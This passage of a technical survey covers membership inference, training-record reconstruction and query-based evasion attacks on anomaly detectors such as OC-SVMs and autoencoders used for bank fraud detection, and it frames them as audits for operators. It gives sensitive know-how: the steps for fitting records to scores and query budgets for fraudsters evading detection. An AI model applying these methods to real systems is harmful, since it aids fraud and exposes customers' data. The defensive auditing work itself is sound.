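A comparison with reference models can replace the rule. The following is a derivation from the training problem, with no experiment behind it. Let J be everything the OC-SVM minimises apart from the penalty for the candidate record x, and let ℓ be that penalty. Training without x gives a solution θ₀ that minimises J. Training with x gives a solution θ₁ that minimises J + ℓ. Therefore

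J(θ₁) + ℓ(θ₁) ≤ J(θ₀) + ℓ(θ₀), and J(θ₀) ≤ J(θ₁).

Adding the two inequalities gives ℓ(θ₁) ≤ ℓ(θ₀). In an OC-SVM, the penalty is proportional to how far f(x) falls below zero, so training on a record can never push it further outside the boundary, as long as the tester keeps the kernel and the cap on the weights the same.

If the detector trained without record x already accepts x, adding x to the training data gives it zero weight and leaves the detector unchanged. If that detector rejects x, training on x gives it a positive weight and either moves it to the boundary or leaves it outside, but never moves it into the interior.

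This gives a test very different from Li and Zhang's. The tester records the candidate's signed distance to the boundary, positive inside and negative outside, for the real detector and for both groups of reference models, then computes the likelihood ratio as before. For the payment of 9, models trained with it give a distance of 0, and models trained without it, whose interval ends at 5, give −4. An observed distance of 0 therefore points to membership. A record well inside the normal region has a ratio of exactly 1, because its distance has the same distribution whether or not the record was in the training data, so the test correctly gives no verdict.

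The derivation also implies that an OC-SVM can reveal membership if it returns precise scores. A training record on the boundary has f(x) = 0, up to the precision of the software. An unseen record would score zero only by coincidence or because it duplicates a training record. An attacker whose candidate scores almost exactly zero therefore has strong evidence of membership without training any reference models. Coarse features, such as amounts in whole hundreds of euros, make a coincidence more likely. LiRA's bell curve fits the spike at zero poorly, so a tester should count these scores separately.

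The inequality holds for any detector that exactly minimises a sum of penalties. Autoencoders rarely reach the exact minimum, so for them it describes a tendency, and their training records can move well inside the boundary, as in the worked example. The inequality does not apply to isolation forests, which do not minimise such a sum. For both autoencoders and isolation forests, the operator has to measure the effect with reference models.

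Some systems show analysts which features contributed most to an alarm, and these explanations can make the tests easier. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that use such explanations, reports that an explanation can reveal the distance to the boundary or guide the attacker's changes to a record. An operator who shows explanations should include them in the audit.

### What experiments on similar models found

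Membership experiments on one-class detectors are very hard to find. None of the experiments below attacked an OC-SVM, an isolation forest or an intrusion detector trained on normal traffic. *Membership Inference Attack with Partial Features* discusses anomaly detection, but only as the attacker's tool. The closest evidence comes from models that share part of a detector's design.

Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, tested networks trained on heart recordings. Two of the networks learned by filling in hidden parts of a recording, so their reconstruction error is the same kind of number that an autoencoder detector uses as its anomaly score. The attacker saw only this error. For each person, the attack took up to 2,000 ten-second windows, averaged each window's error over eight maskings, and averaged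 the 50 lowest results. The table shows the results for the two networks, a convolutional network (CNN) and a transformer, with the cut-off set for a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Recordings | CNN: AUC | CNN: members found | Transformer: AUC | Transformer: members found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUTQDB | 0.944 | 66.7% | 0.556 | 14.3% |
| CHFDB | 0.760 | 60.0% | 0.720 | 62.5% |
| LTDB | 0.533 | 0% | 0.574 | 33.3% |
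| MITDB | 0.563 | 6.3% | 0.606 | 32.0% |
| SHAREE | 0.490 | 0% | 0.599 | 0% |

The high figures come from small groups of patients, and the attack found nobody in SHAREE, by far the largest collection. This fits the idea that each person has less influence in a large training set. But the small groups also have too few people to support a rate at 1% false positives. CHFDB supplied 215,177 windows, one starting every five seconds in recordings of 20 to 24 hours, so they came from roughly 12 to 15 people. With so few people, a single false positive gives a rate far above 1%.

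A larger problem is that Wang and colleagues took the non-members from other collections, made with different devices on different patients. The network may therefore rebuild the members' recordings better because it was trained on recordings from the same device, regardless of the patient. They acknowledge this and argue that recognising the contributing hospital is a privacy risk too. That may be true for a hospital, but a bank cannot use these figures to judge how well an attacker would distinguish one customer from another.

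Comparing members with non-members is cleaner when both come from the same source. In *Uncovering Memorization in Time-Series Imputation Models*, Taleb, Laurent and Gazeau (2026) attacked models that fill gaps in electricity readings. They split each dataset at random into members and non-members. The attacker blanked out one day in a month of readings, had the model fill it in, and measured the error. The attacker then divided this error by that of a single reference model trained without the private data.

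For an autoencoder trained on readings from buildings, reconstruction error alone had an AUC of 0.42, which is worse than guessing. Dividing it by the reference model's error raised the AUC to 0.77. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the share of training records found rose from 8% to 45%. For an autoencoder trained first on public data and then on private data, the share rose from 12% to 56%. These gains required only one reference model, which supports using reference models to test detectors that score by reconstruction error.

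A false-positive rate of 10% is very lenient, though. If 1 in 100 candidates were a member and an attacker found 45% of members at that rate, only about 4% of the records they flagged would be members. The autoencoder's average error was also higher on new readings (0.20) than on its training readings (0.15), so a less overfitted model might leak less.

*Training data membership inference via Gaussian process meta-modeling* (2025) includes an experiment on a supervised classifier trained on card payments labelled as fraud or genuine. The classifier was trained on 60% of a sample containing all 492 frauds in a public dataset and an equal number of genuine payments. A second model predicted whether whole batches of payments came from the training data. It reached an AUC of 0.959 and identified 60% of the batches that did, at a stated false-positive rate of 1%.

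These numbers are much weaker evidence than they look. The final test had only 40 non-member batches, so one error would have been 2.5%, and even no errors would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%. The 80 test batches were a fifth of the total, which implies about 200 non-member batches drawn from fewer than 200 held-out payments. The same payments must have appeared in many batches, and the second model could have learned to recognise them. One of its inputs also came from training the target for a few more rounds on each batch, which an outsider with only query access could not do. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a fraud detector reveals one customer's payment.

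### How serious the threat is

Two studies from the same Spanish research group argue that membership tests overstate the danger. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) repeated LiRA on models trained with standard methods to reduce overfitting. On CIFAR-10, the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1% fell from 10.3% to 2.7%, and to 0.5% when the models also started from a network already trained on other images. Accuracy on new images rose from 93.6% to 94.1% and then 97.0%. On a dataset of shopping records, which resemble a bank's data more than photographs do, the share of members found fell from 4.5% to 0.8%, with a small loss of accuracy.

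The re-test also removed an advantage that earlier attackers had. Carlini and colleagues had picked the cut-off using the target's own scores on known members and non-members, which an outsider doesn't have. When Jebreel and colleagues instead used the reference models to set a cut-off for a false-positive rate of 0.001%, the actual rate differed from that. With a 1% prior chance of membership, about 67% of the records flagged for CIFAR-10 models with protection against overfitting were members, on average, and 49% for those that also started from a trained network. The results varied widely between targets.

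The set of flagged records was also unstable. Jebreel and colleagues repeated the experiment 12 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seeds. The runs flagged 4,833 images altogether, but only 367 of them were flagged in all 12. The rankings were more stable, with any two runs sharing on average 330 of their 500 most exposed images. An operator can therefore use LiRA to find the most exposed part of the training data, but the list of records flagged by a single run is not reliable.

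In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) reviewed 13 attacks across 61 attack-dataset combinations and asked whether each was reliable, feasible to run, and aimed at a model that might realistically be deployed. Only 16 combinations stayed reliable when 10% of candidates were members, and no attack met all the conditions. The review also describes a paradox in which a person can plausibly deny that a matching record is theirs if the training data cover only part of a population, but membership reveals nothing new if the data cover everyone.

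The paradox is less convincing for a private bank. Its detector may be trained on every customer's payments, so the data are complete, but membership still reveals to outsiders who the customers are. The review accepts that revealing membership in a sensitive group, such as people in addiction treatment, can violate privacy.

The review also rates any attack that needs two or more extra models as computationally demanding, a standard that suits large neural networks better than small detectors. If an OC-SVM takes a minute to fit, 256 reference models take a little over four hours on one computer. An outsider would probably have more trouble finding the data to train them on.

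Poor reproducibility is only partly reassuring. If the model now in use exposes a customer's payment, it does not help that customer that another random seed would have hidden it. If retraining exposes different people each time, an operator who publishes a new model every month may expose more people in total.

The critics' own group has also found that some records remain at risk even in a well-trained model. Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, examined an image classifier that reached 91.8% accuracy on new images after measures against overfitting. A simple attack still had an AUC of 0.56. The training records it identified most reliably were mostly outliers in their class, such as a cat behind a red net and a tiny bird in a blue sky. One-class detectors are probably even more exposed to this weakness, because kernel methods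 build the boundary from such records.

This also limits the usefulness of a check that Jebreel and colleagues suggest in the LiRA re-test. Across 41 model configurations, LiRA did better when the average loss on new data was many times the average loss on training data, and much worse when the ratio was below 2. An operator can make a similar comparison with anomaly scores in a few minutes, and a large gap is a good reason to run a full audit. A small gap does not rule out leakage from an OC-SVM, because a few dozen exposed customers hardly change an average over 50,000.

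The critics are probably right that a single positive result from a well-trained autoencoder with a large training set suggests a record was in the training data but doesn't prove it. The derivation above gives more cause for concern about records on the boundary of an OC-SVM that returns precise scores, regardless of the average gap. Nobody appears to have measured how often an attacker could exploit this in practice. An operator who needs a firm limit rather than an estimate can train with differential privacy, which caps how much an attacker can learn from any such test.

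Attackers can also use membership tests to help recover unknown records. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (2026) proves that a sufficiently accurate membership test yields a reconstruction attack. The attacker runs the test on a set of candidates and keeps those the test flags as members. The theorem assumes a strong attacker who has the trained model and knows the distribution the data came from.

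Suppose an attacker knows everything about a payment except its amount, which is a whole number of euros up to 5,000. Trying every amount takes 5,000 tests. At a false-positive rate of 1%, about 50 wrong amounts would pass the test, and at 0.1% about five would. With a smooth detector, many of these wrong amounts would probably be close to the right one, so the attacker could learn roughly how much the customer spent even without identifying the exact amount.

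## Testing whether scores allow training records to be reconstructed

Trying every possible amount works only for an attacker who already knows the rest of the payment. If a kernel detector returns exact scores, an attacker may be able to recover whole records without knowing any of them beforehand.

Suppose a detector stores a single payment of 9, in hundreds of euros, and returns s(x) = w · exp(−0.1(x − 9)²), where w is a weight. The attacker knows the kernel and its setting γ = 0.1, but not the weight or the payment. They query 1 and 2 and get 0.00166 and 0.00745. Dividing one answer by the other cancels the weight, and taking the logarithm leaves

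ln(s(2)/s(1)) = 0.1(2c − 3), where c is the stored payment.

The left side is 1.5, so c is 9. Both queries were far from 9, and with label-only access they would only have set off an alarm. But the method needs precise scores, because rounding these to two decimals would give 0.00 and 0.01, which have no usable ratio.

When a detector stores many records, their kernels overlap and this formula no longer works. The attacker then has to find the records by numerical fitting.

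### Fitting candidate records to the scores

For an OC-SVM, the attack that Barzilai and colleagues designed works on the weighted sum of kernels without the constant ρ, s(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ). A tester can run it as follows:

1. Create n candidate records with random feature values and random weights.
2. Draw m query points, preferably from a distribution close to that of the training data, and record the detector's answer to each.
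3. Work out what the sum would be at each query point if the candidates were the stored records. The fitting loss is the average squared difference between these values and the detector's answers.
4. Adjust the candidates and their weights by gradient descent, which moves each number a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Repeat until the loss stops falling.
5. Read off the candidates as the reconstructed records.

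No query depends on an earlier answer, so an attacker can collect the answers over weeks and do all the fitting later on their own computer. The query points don't need labels, so for a fraud detector they could be invented payments.

### When the scores determine the records

Barzilai and colleagues prove that the fit recovers every stored record, with probability 1 over the random choice of queries, under these conditions:

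- The answers are exact.
- The attacker knows the kernel, and it is strictly positive definite, which means that the table of kernel values between any distinct records is an invertible matrix. It must also be smooth in a technical sense (analytic), except at isolated points. The Gaussian kernel qualifies, as does the Laplace kernel, exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖), which has a sharp peak at each record.
- There are at least as many candidates as stored records.
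- The number of queries is more than n(d + 2), where n is the number of candidates and d the number of features, and the queries come from a continuous distribution.
- The fit reaches a global minimum of the loss.

A linear kernel fails the second condition because its sum depends on the records only through their weighted total. Many different sets of records therefore give identical scores.

For the main step of the proof, suppose two sets of records, all with non-zero weights, give the same sum at every input. Subtracting one sum from the other leaves a weighted sum of kernels that is zero everywhere, including at the records. Let K be the matrix of kernel values between all these records, and let b hold their weights in the difference. Then Kb = 0, and because K is invertible, b must be zero. A record in only one set would keep its non-zero weight in b, so the two sets must contain the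 same records with the same weights.

The rest of the proof shows that if the two sums agree on enough random queries, they agree everywhere. Each of the n candidates has d feature values and one weight, so there are n(d + 1) unknowns, and each query gives one equation. The bound includes another n queries to allow for kernels with isolated sharp points. A Gaussian kernel has none, so any number of queries above n(d + 1) is enough.

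The theorem doesn't provide a method for reaching the global minimum. Gradient descent can get stuck at a poorer fit, and Barzilai and colleagues don't establish how hard it is to get close to the best fit.

### An OC-SVM with 50 support vectors

If an OC-SVM is trained on 1,000 records with 20 features, and 50 of the records become support vectors, satisfying the bound takes more than 50 × 22 = 1,100 queries. An attacker who doesn't know the number of support vectors can guess high. With 200 candidates, the bound rises to 4,400 queries, and each surplus candidate either gets zero weight or duplicates a real record and shares its weight.

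The other 950 records have zero weight, so no fit can recover them. At best, the attack gives someone with score access the records stored in the model file. The recovered weights also show which of these records the detector rejects, because every record outside the boundary has the largest possible weight.

An attacker can easily work around the constant ρ. In scikit-learn, `score_samples` returns the sum without subtracting ρ, while `decision_function` subtracts it. An attacker who sees only the output of `decision_function` can query an absurd input, such as a payment of ten billion euros. With a Gaussian kernel, every term of the sum is then practically zero, so the output is about −ρ. Adding ρ back to the other outputs gives the sums that the theorem requires. If the system refuses absurd inputs, the attacker can fit ρ as one more unknown.

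The kernel may be easy to guess because the library uses a Gaussian kernel by default. If the operator has rescaled every feature to mean 0 and variance 1, as is common, the default γ is 1 divided by the number of features, here 1/20 = 0.05. However, the attacker may not know the means and standard deviations used for rescaling. In that case, the kernel has a different, unknown width for each feature in the original units.

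Submitting suitable queries may be harder, especially for an outsider testing stolen cards. The realistic attacker is someone who can send complete feature lists to a scoring service, such as an employee, a partner bank or a customer of the vendor. Even then, packet counts and merchant categories take only discrete values, while the theorem draws its queries from a continuous range. An attacker can still run the fit on discrete queries, but the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

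### What the experiments recovered

Reconstructing training records from a model's scores goes back at least to Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. They attacked kernel logistic regression, a classifier that computes its probabilities from kernels centred on training records. Their model stored 20 images of handwritten digits, and each query returned ten probabilities, one per digit. The attack solved 50,000 equations in 1,490 unknowns and recovered recognisable copies of individual training images.

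Tramèr and colleagues also used only ten candidates to attack a model that stored 1,257 images. The recovered images looked like averages of all the images of a digit. A tester who recovers only typical records should therefore try more candidates before concluding that the detector is safe.

The experiment closest to anomaly detection is a small demonstration by Barzilai and colleagues on a kernel density estimate. They drew ten points with two features from two overlapping clusters, fitted the estimate, and queried it on a grid. The attack started with candidate points at random positions and ended with them on the ten training points. It was not given the kernel width and had to fit that too, a case the theorem does not cover. A density estimate gives every record the same weight, so all the training data are exposed, including ordinary records that would have zero weight in an OC-SVM.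 But this was one example with ten points, and a real detector is trained on thousands of records with many more features.

In the larger experiments, Barzilai and colleagues attacked classifiers and regression models trained on 500 images from either CIFAR-10 or a collection of celebrity faces. They counted a training image as matched if it and a reconstruction were each other's nearest neighbours. Such a match can still be a poor copy, so they also counted the matches that fell below a cut-off on a measure of visual difference.

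| Images | Attacked model | Kernel | Matched | Matched at high quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Kernel regression | Laplace | 81.2% | 77% |
| CIFAR-10 | Kernel regression | Gaussian | 67.8% | 62.2% |
| Faces | Kernel regression | Laplace | 81.2% | 57% |
| Faces | Kernel regression | Gaussian | 57.4% | 40.4% |
| Faces | SVM | Laplace | 25.0% | 1.8% |
| Faces | SVM | Gaussian | 50.8% | 3.4% |

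Face reconstructions from SVMs are much worse than those from kernel regression, and an OC-SVM is more like an SVM. This is only mildly reassuring, because Barzilai and colleagues saw no clear difference between attacks on SVMs and on kernel regression with CIFAR-10. Something about the face experiment may explain the gap on faces. Their SVMs also separated labelled classes, and the team trained them by gradient descent instead of with the usual solver. Nobody appears to have published the same test on an OC-SVM.

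Guessing high also helped in practice. Using 700 candidates instead of 500 raised the share of CIFAR-10 images matched under the Laplace kernel from 81.2% to 96.6%, all at high quality. Reconstructions got worse when γ, which sets the kernel's width, was very small or very large.

The attacks on CIFAR-10 used 500,000 queries and took about 11 hours on one high-end graphics processor. That is about a third of the 1,537,000 queries in the theorem's bound for 500 images of 3,072 numbers each. But each query returned ten numbers, one per class, and so supplied ten equations, while a query to an anomaly detector supplies only one. With 20 features instead of 3,072, this hardly matters, because a few thousand queries would still be enough for 50 support vectors. No published experiment seems to have tested whether the fit succeeds on payments or network flows.

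### Scoring a reconstruction test

Operators know their own detector's true support vectors, so they can run the attack and count how many it recovers. It makes sense to start with full-precision scores and the correct kernel, then repeat the test with the scores that users see. If the attack fails even in the first test, they should restart it from several random positions and with more candidates before relying on the result.

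For tables of mixed features, *SoK* warns that a low average error can hide the exact recovery of one sensitive feature, and recommends reporting success for each feature separately. It also recommends comparing the attack with what an attacker could guess without it. If 90% of a bank's payments are domestic, an attack that gets the merchant's country right 90% of the time does no better than guessing "domestic" every time. A useful baseline is to match the support vectors against records that were not used to train the detector. The reconstructed records should be much closer to the support vectors than those records are.

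An outside attacker has no list of true records to check reconstructions against. Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, considers this a major weakness of reconstruction in general, because a plausible-looking record need not be a real one. The objection applies less to attacks on kernel detectors. If the theorem's conditions hold and the loss is zero, the candidates with non-zero weight are real records. In practice the loss will be small but not zero, but the attacker can still check whether the fitted sum predicts the answers to new queries and whether different random starts lead to the same candidates. A candidate that keeps recurring is probably a real record, although these checks don't prove it.

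### Inexact scores and alarms

The theorem requires exact scores, and even a small error can hide individual records. Suppose a detector stores payments of €450 and €550 with a weight of ½ each, and uses a Gaussian kernel with γ = 0.01 for amounts in hundreds of euros. Replacing both with a single payment of €500 and a weight of 1 changes the kernel sum by at most about 0.0025. An attacker who sees scores with errors larger than this can't tell the two cases apart, but would still learn that somebody spent around €500.

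Astronomers and microscopists face the same problem when they try to separate blurred points of light. In *Superresolution without Separation*, Schiebinger, Robeva and Recht (2015) prove that more than 2M exact measurements are enough to locate M Gaussian-blurred sources on a line, however close together they are. The 2M matches the count n(d + 1) with n = M and d = 1. Their method also solves a convex problem, so it avoids getting stuck at a poor fit. However, the proof covers only one dimension, and they note that noisy measurements may require some distance between the sources.

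*A mathematical theory of computational resolution limit in one dimension* (2019) shows how slowly greater precision improves resolution. For a slightly different kind of blur, it constructs n sources that noise makes indistinguishable from n − 1. The spacing between these sources shrinks only as the noise to the power 1/(2n − 2). Reducing the spacing tenfold therefore requires cutting the noise by a factor of 100 for two sources and 100 million for five.

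These results suggest that records in a tight cluster are the hardest to recover from rounded scores. An isolated record is probably much easier to recover, because nearby scores depend almost entirely on it. The amount of rounding needed to protect such a record in a real detector has not been tested.

The theorem doesn't apply when attackers see only labels, because its proof compares the values of two sums. Tramèr and colleagues showed that such attackers can still copy several kinds of classifier to more than 99% agreement, using up to 100 times as many queries. But a copy that raises the same alarms doesn't have to contain the same records, as the earlier example of a circular boundary showed. It is unclear how often a more irregular boundary would reveal the training records.

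### Detectors built from neural networks

Autoencoder and Deep SVDD scores are not sums of kernels on training records, so this attack doesn't apply to them. Research on reconstructing training records from neural networks mostly concerns attackers with white-box access to networks trained on labelled data, and the results are mixed.

Iurada, Bombari and colleagues (2025), in *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)*, argue that the whole training set becomes recoverable once a model has many more parameters than there are numbers in the training data. They recovered all 100 training images from a simple network, in which only the last layer is trained, when it had ten times as many parameters as there were numbers in the images, and they also had success with deeper networks. A detector trained on 50,000 payments with 20 features has a million numbers in its training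 data, so an autoencoder with a few thousand weights has far too few parameters to meet this condition.

In *No Prior, No Leakage*, Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) studied a well-known reconstruction attack on two-class networks. They proved that infinitely many other sets of records can satisfy the attack's equations as well as the true training set does. If the training data don't span the feature space, some of these false sets are arbitrarily far from the true one. Traffic data often have this property, for example when one feature is the total of two others. But an attacker who knows about the total can rule out many false sets, and Refael and colleagues found that the attack works better the more the attacker knows in advance. These results don't show how much an autoencoder's scores reveal about its training data.

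### From membership tests to reconstruction

If a detector isn't built from kernels, an attacker can still test candidate records one by one for membership in the training data. In *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, the attacker tests n²/δ candidates, where n is the number of training records and δ is a small failure probability, and the test's false-positive rate must be of the order of δ²/n². The attack then has a probability close to 1 of returning only genuine training records, and it finds roughly the share of them that the test can detect.

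With 1,000 training records and δ = 1%, that means 100 million candidates and a false-positive rate of about one in ten billion, ignoring constants. A membership test with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the level Carlini and colleagues reported for image classifiers, would flag about 100,000 wrong candidates and at most 1,000 right ones.

The theorem also assumes that the attacker chooses the candidate records first and that the training data is then drawn from them at random. A bank's payment data isn't produced this way. The paper then proves that, for a class of convex learning problems, every method that learns accurately on all data distributions exposes a fixed share of its training records for at least one of those distributions. But the proof requires the number of features to grow at least as fast as n⁸, where n is the number of training records. For 1,000 records, that is about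 10²⁴ features. The result concerns the limits of learning and has very little bearing on a fraud detector with 20 features.

Without a ready-made list, the number of candidates quickly becomes too large to search. If each of 20 features could take ten equally likely values, there would be 10²⁰ possible records, about as many as there are 66-bit encryption keys. Domingo-Ferrer considers even a 64-bit search infeasible. He notes that an attacker could test only the most likely combinations, but these common records are less sensitive than unusual ones. Fitting kernels to scores avoids this limitation because it can move the candidates towards a payment that nobody would have thought to test.

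## Measuring how many queries evasion needs

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how many queries an evader needs to find an accepted input that still does most of the intended damage. They were studying spam filters, but their measure works for any detector that outputs alarm or no alarm. From it, the operator learns the minimum share of the attack an evader has to give up and how many queries it takes to get close to that minimum.

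### The cost of changing an attack

The attacker starts with the attack they would most like to carry out, a, which sets off an alarm. Changing it costs them something, which Lowd and Meek measure as

cost(x) = Σ c_d |x_d − a_d|,

where x_d is the value of feature d and c_d is the price of changing that feature by one unit. This is a weighted ℓ₁ distance, meaning that the costs of the separate changes add up. The minimal adversarial cost (MAC) is the lowest cost at which the detector accepts anything. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, set the attacker the goal of finding an accepted input that costs at most 1 + ε times the MAC.

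The earlier detector accepts payments from 2 to 9, in hundreds of euros. If a fraudster wants to spend 21, the closest accepted payment is 9, so the MAC is 21 − 9 = 12. With ε = 0.1, the cost can be at most 1.1 × 12 = 13.2, which allows any payment from 7.8 to 9.

Suppose the fraudster knows that the detector accepts 5 and rejects 20, which puts the MAC between 1 and 16. Because the goal is a ratio, the search tries the geometric mean of the two bounds, √(1 × 16) = 4, which means a payment of 17. The detector rejects 17, then 13 and 9.69, and accepts 7.55 and 8.66. The MAC must now lie between 11.31 and 12.34, a ratio of 1.09, so the search stops after five queries with a payment of €866. The fraudster has lost 3% more than necessary. They know that the largest training payment is between €866 and €969, whereas the ten-query search described earlier found it to within €1.56.

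In general, each step replaces the ratio between the bounds with its square root, so the number of steps is

L = ⌈log₂( log₂(upper bound / lower bound) / log₂(1 + ε) )⌉.

If the bounds start a factor of 1,024 apart and ε = 0.1, the search takes log₂(10 / 0.1375) = 6.2 steps, rounded up to 7. With one feature, seven steps take seven queries. With 20 features, the attacker has to find out at each step whether the detector accepts anything within a given cost, and how hard this is depends on the shape of the two regions.

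### Which region is convex

A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Lowd and Meek studied linear detectors, whose boundary is flat, so the normal region and the alarm region are both convex. Their attacker starts with an input that raises an alarm and replaces its feature values one at a time with those of an accepted input until the detector's answer flips. The last feature changed must affect the decision, and a search along each other feature measures its weight relative to that one. The attacker can then evade at the lowest cost by changing only the feature that has the most effect per unit of cost.

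Nelson and colleagues extended the theory to detectors with only one convex region. The main families of anomaly detector fall out as follows.

| Detector | Normal region convex? | Alarm region convex? |
|---|---|---|
| OC-SVM with a linear kernel | Yes | Yes |
| Plain ball or single Gaussian | Yes | No |
| Gaussian-kernel OC-SVM or SVDD, kernel density estimate, nearest neighbours, isolation forest, autoencoder | Usually not | Usually not |

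If a detector's normal region is bounded, its alarm region cannot be convex, because a straight line between two alarm points on opposite sides of the normal region passes through it. Results for convex alarm regions therefore apply mainly to one-sided detectors, such as a linear rule that raises an alarm when a weighted sum exceeds a threshold.

### A convex alarm region

The inputs within a given ℓ₁ cost of the ideal attack form a ball with 2D corners, where D is the number of features (with two features, the ball is a diamond). Each corner raises or lowers one feature of the ideal attack, and every other point in the ball is a weighted average of the corners. If the alarm region is convex and every corner sets off an alarm, then so does every other point in the ball, and the MAC is at least that cost. If the detector accepts any corner, the MAC is at most that cost.

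Each step of the search therefore takes at most 2D queries. With 20 features and seven steps, the attacker needs at most 2 × 20 × 7 = 280 queries. If the attacker cannot change five of the features, the search skips them and the limit falls to 210.

Nelson and colleagues also give a variant that follows one direction for about √L steps before checking the others. Its limit is L + (2⌈√L⌉ + 1) × 2D, or 287 queries here, so it saves nothing. At ε = 0.05 the search needs eight steps, and the variant's limit of 288 is below the simple method's 320.

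No method can guarantee success with fewer queries than the larger of D and L, which is 20 here. With fewer than 20 queries, all the alarms the attacker has seen lie in one flat slice of the 20-dimensional space. The alarm region could be a thin sliver around that slice, with accepted inputs that suit the attacker much better just to either side, and the attacker could not tell.

### A convex normal region

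The corner test fails when the detector's normal region is a ball. Suppose the region is a circle of radius 1 around (3, 3) and the ideal attack is at (0, 0). Each corner changes one feature and leaves the other at 0, so it lies on an axis, and the circle doesn't reach either axis. Every corner the attacker tries would raise an alarm, whatever its cost, even though the detector accepts (2.3, 2.3) at a cost of 4.6. The figure of 280 queries therefore does not apply to such detectors.

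Nelson and colleagues instead use a randomised search by Bertsimas and Vempala. The attacker needs one accepted input to start from, and the normal region must have some thickness in every direction. After some preliminary queries (of order D⁴) to work out how to rescale the region so that it is roughly round, the search goes like this:

1. Choose a target cost between the current bounds.
2. Draw random points from the normal region. From an accepted input, pick a random direction, use queries to find a random accepted point along that line, and repeat from there. It takes about D³ moves to get one properly random point, and the search needs about D points.
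3. If any point costs no more than the target, use its cost as the new upper bound and return to step 1.
4. Otherwise, average half of the points and cut the region with a plane through that average. Angle the plane so that everything cheaper than the average lies on one side, and discard the other side. With high probability, at most two thirds of the volume remains.
5. Return to step 2 with the smaller region. After about D cuts without success, conclude that the detector very probably accepts nothing at the target cost, and make the target the new lower bound.

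Multiplying D cuts by D points and D³ moves gives a query count of order D⁵. For 20 features, that is 3.2 million queries, ignoring constants and logarithms, which would take 37 days at one query per second.

Later work on optimisation has made this much less reassuring. Lee, Sidford and Vempala (2017), in *Efficient Convex Optimization with Membership Oracles*, minimise a convex function over a convex set, using only yes-or-no answers about which points belong to the set. Near-optimal evasion of a convex normal region has exactly this form. Their method needs about D cutting planes and finds each with about D queries, by measuring how the distance to the boundary changes when the starting point moves slightly. The total grows as D², which is 400 for 20 features, again before constants and logarithms. The guarantee differs slightly, because the error is a share of the whole range of costs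 and the final point may lie slightly outside the region. An attacker can ask for a smaller error, which increases only the logarithmic factor. Neither paper ran its search on a real detector, so the number of queries needed in practice is unknown.

An attacker who knows that the normal region is a ball needs neither method. Starting from any accepted input, they change one feature in both directions until the detector raises an alarm. The midpoint between the two boundary points is the centre's value for that feature. Ten steps of binary search locate each boundary point to within about a thousandth of the starting interval, so 20 features, with two boundary points each, take 400 queries. The attacker then has the centre, and its distance to any of the boundary points is the radius. From these they can calculate the accepted input closest to their intended attack without further queries.

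### Straight-line cost

The results change if the attacker's cost is the straight-line (ℓ₂) distance from the ideal attack. An ℓ₂ ball is round, so it has no corners to test. To show that a convex alarm region contains nearly all of it, the attacker has to place queries all over its surface, and the number required grows exponentially with the number of features. Nelson and colleagues prove that in the worst case every method needs at least

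((1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1))^((D − 2)/2)

queries. For 20 features and ε = 0.1, that is about 7 million. The bound falls quickly for a less demanding attacker. It is about 200 if they accept a cost 50% above the minimum, and 13 if they accept double. The corner test also still works as a rough method, since its 280 queries find an evasion within about 4.9 times the minimum ℓ₂ cost.

The exponential bound gives an operator little assurance, because it holds for the hardest convex alarm region. A linear detector is much easier to evade, since the attacker can measure its weights with Lowd and Meek's method and calculate the nearest accepted point. The bound also doesn't apply to a bounded normal region. If the normal region is convex, the randomised search works for ℓ₂ cost too, with a different cutting plane and the same D⁵ growth.

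### Evasion without the whole boundary

Learning the complete boundary of an arbitrary convex region can take a number of queries exponential in the number of features. Nelson and colleagues' main result is that near-optimal evasion under an ℓ₁ cost takes only a polynomial number. Many detectors may be consistent with the answers the attacker receives, but the attacker needs only one input that evades all of them at low ℓ₁ cost and can leave the rest of the boundary unexplored.

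Lowd and Meek had found something similar for linear filters with yes-or-no features, such as whether a message contains a given word. Finding out whether a particular word affects the filter's answers is NP-complete, so nobody knows a polynomial-time method. Yet if every change counts equally, an attacker can always get within twice the MAC. The attacker starts from an accepted message and keeps undoing changes, or replacing two changes with one, as long as the filter accepts the result.

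The plain ball's answers leak very little about individual records, yet 400 queries are enough to find a nearly optimal way to evade it. A detector that passes a membership or reconstruction test may therefore still be easy to evade, so an operator has to test for both risks.

Leaked records are also of limited use to an attacker facing a convex region. A recovered record gives the attacker an accepted input to start from, but most fraudsters can get one by making an ordinary payment. Better knowledge of the data can narrow the starting bounds. If it reduces the ratio between them from 1,024 to 4, the corner search takes four steps instead of seven, and the limit falls from 280 queries to 160.

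### Alarms, retraining and missing features

The theory weights all queries equally, but an alarm usually harms an attacker much more than an accepted input does. The corner search abandons each cost level at the first accepted corner, so it can have at most seven acceptances in seven steps. If it uses all 280 queries, nearly all of them set off alarms. If the bank blocks a card at every alarm, a fraudster would need about 280 cards.

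Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, propose a more realistic measure:

total cost = (all queries) × c₀ + (flagged queries) × c_flagged,

where c₀ is the small cost of any query and c_flagged is the much larger cost of an alarm. They recommend reporting both counts, so that readers can apply their own prices.

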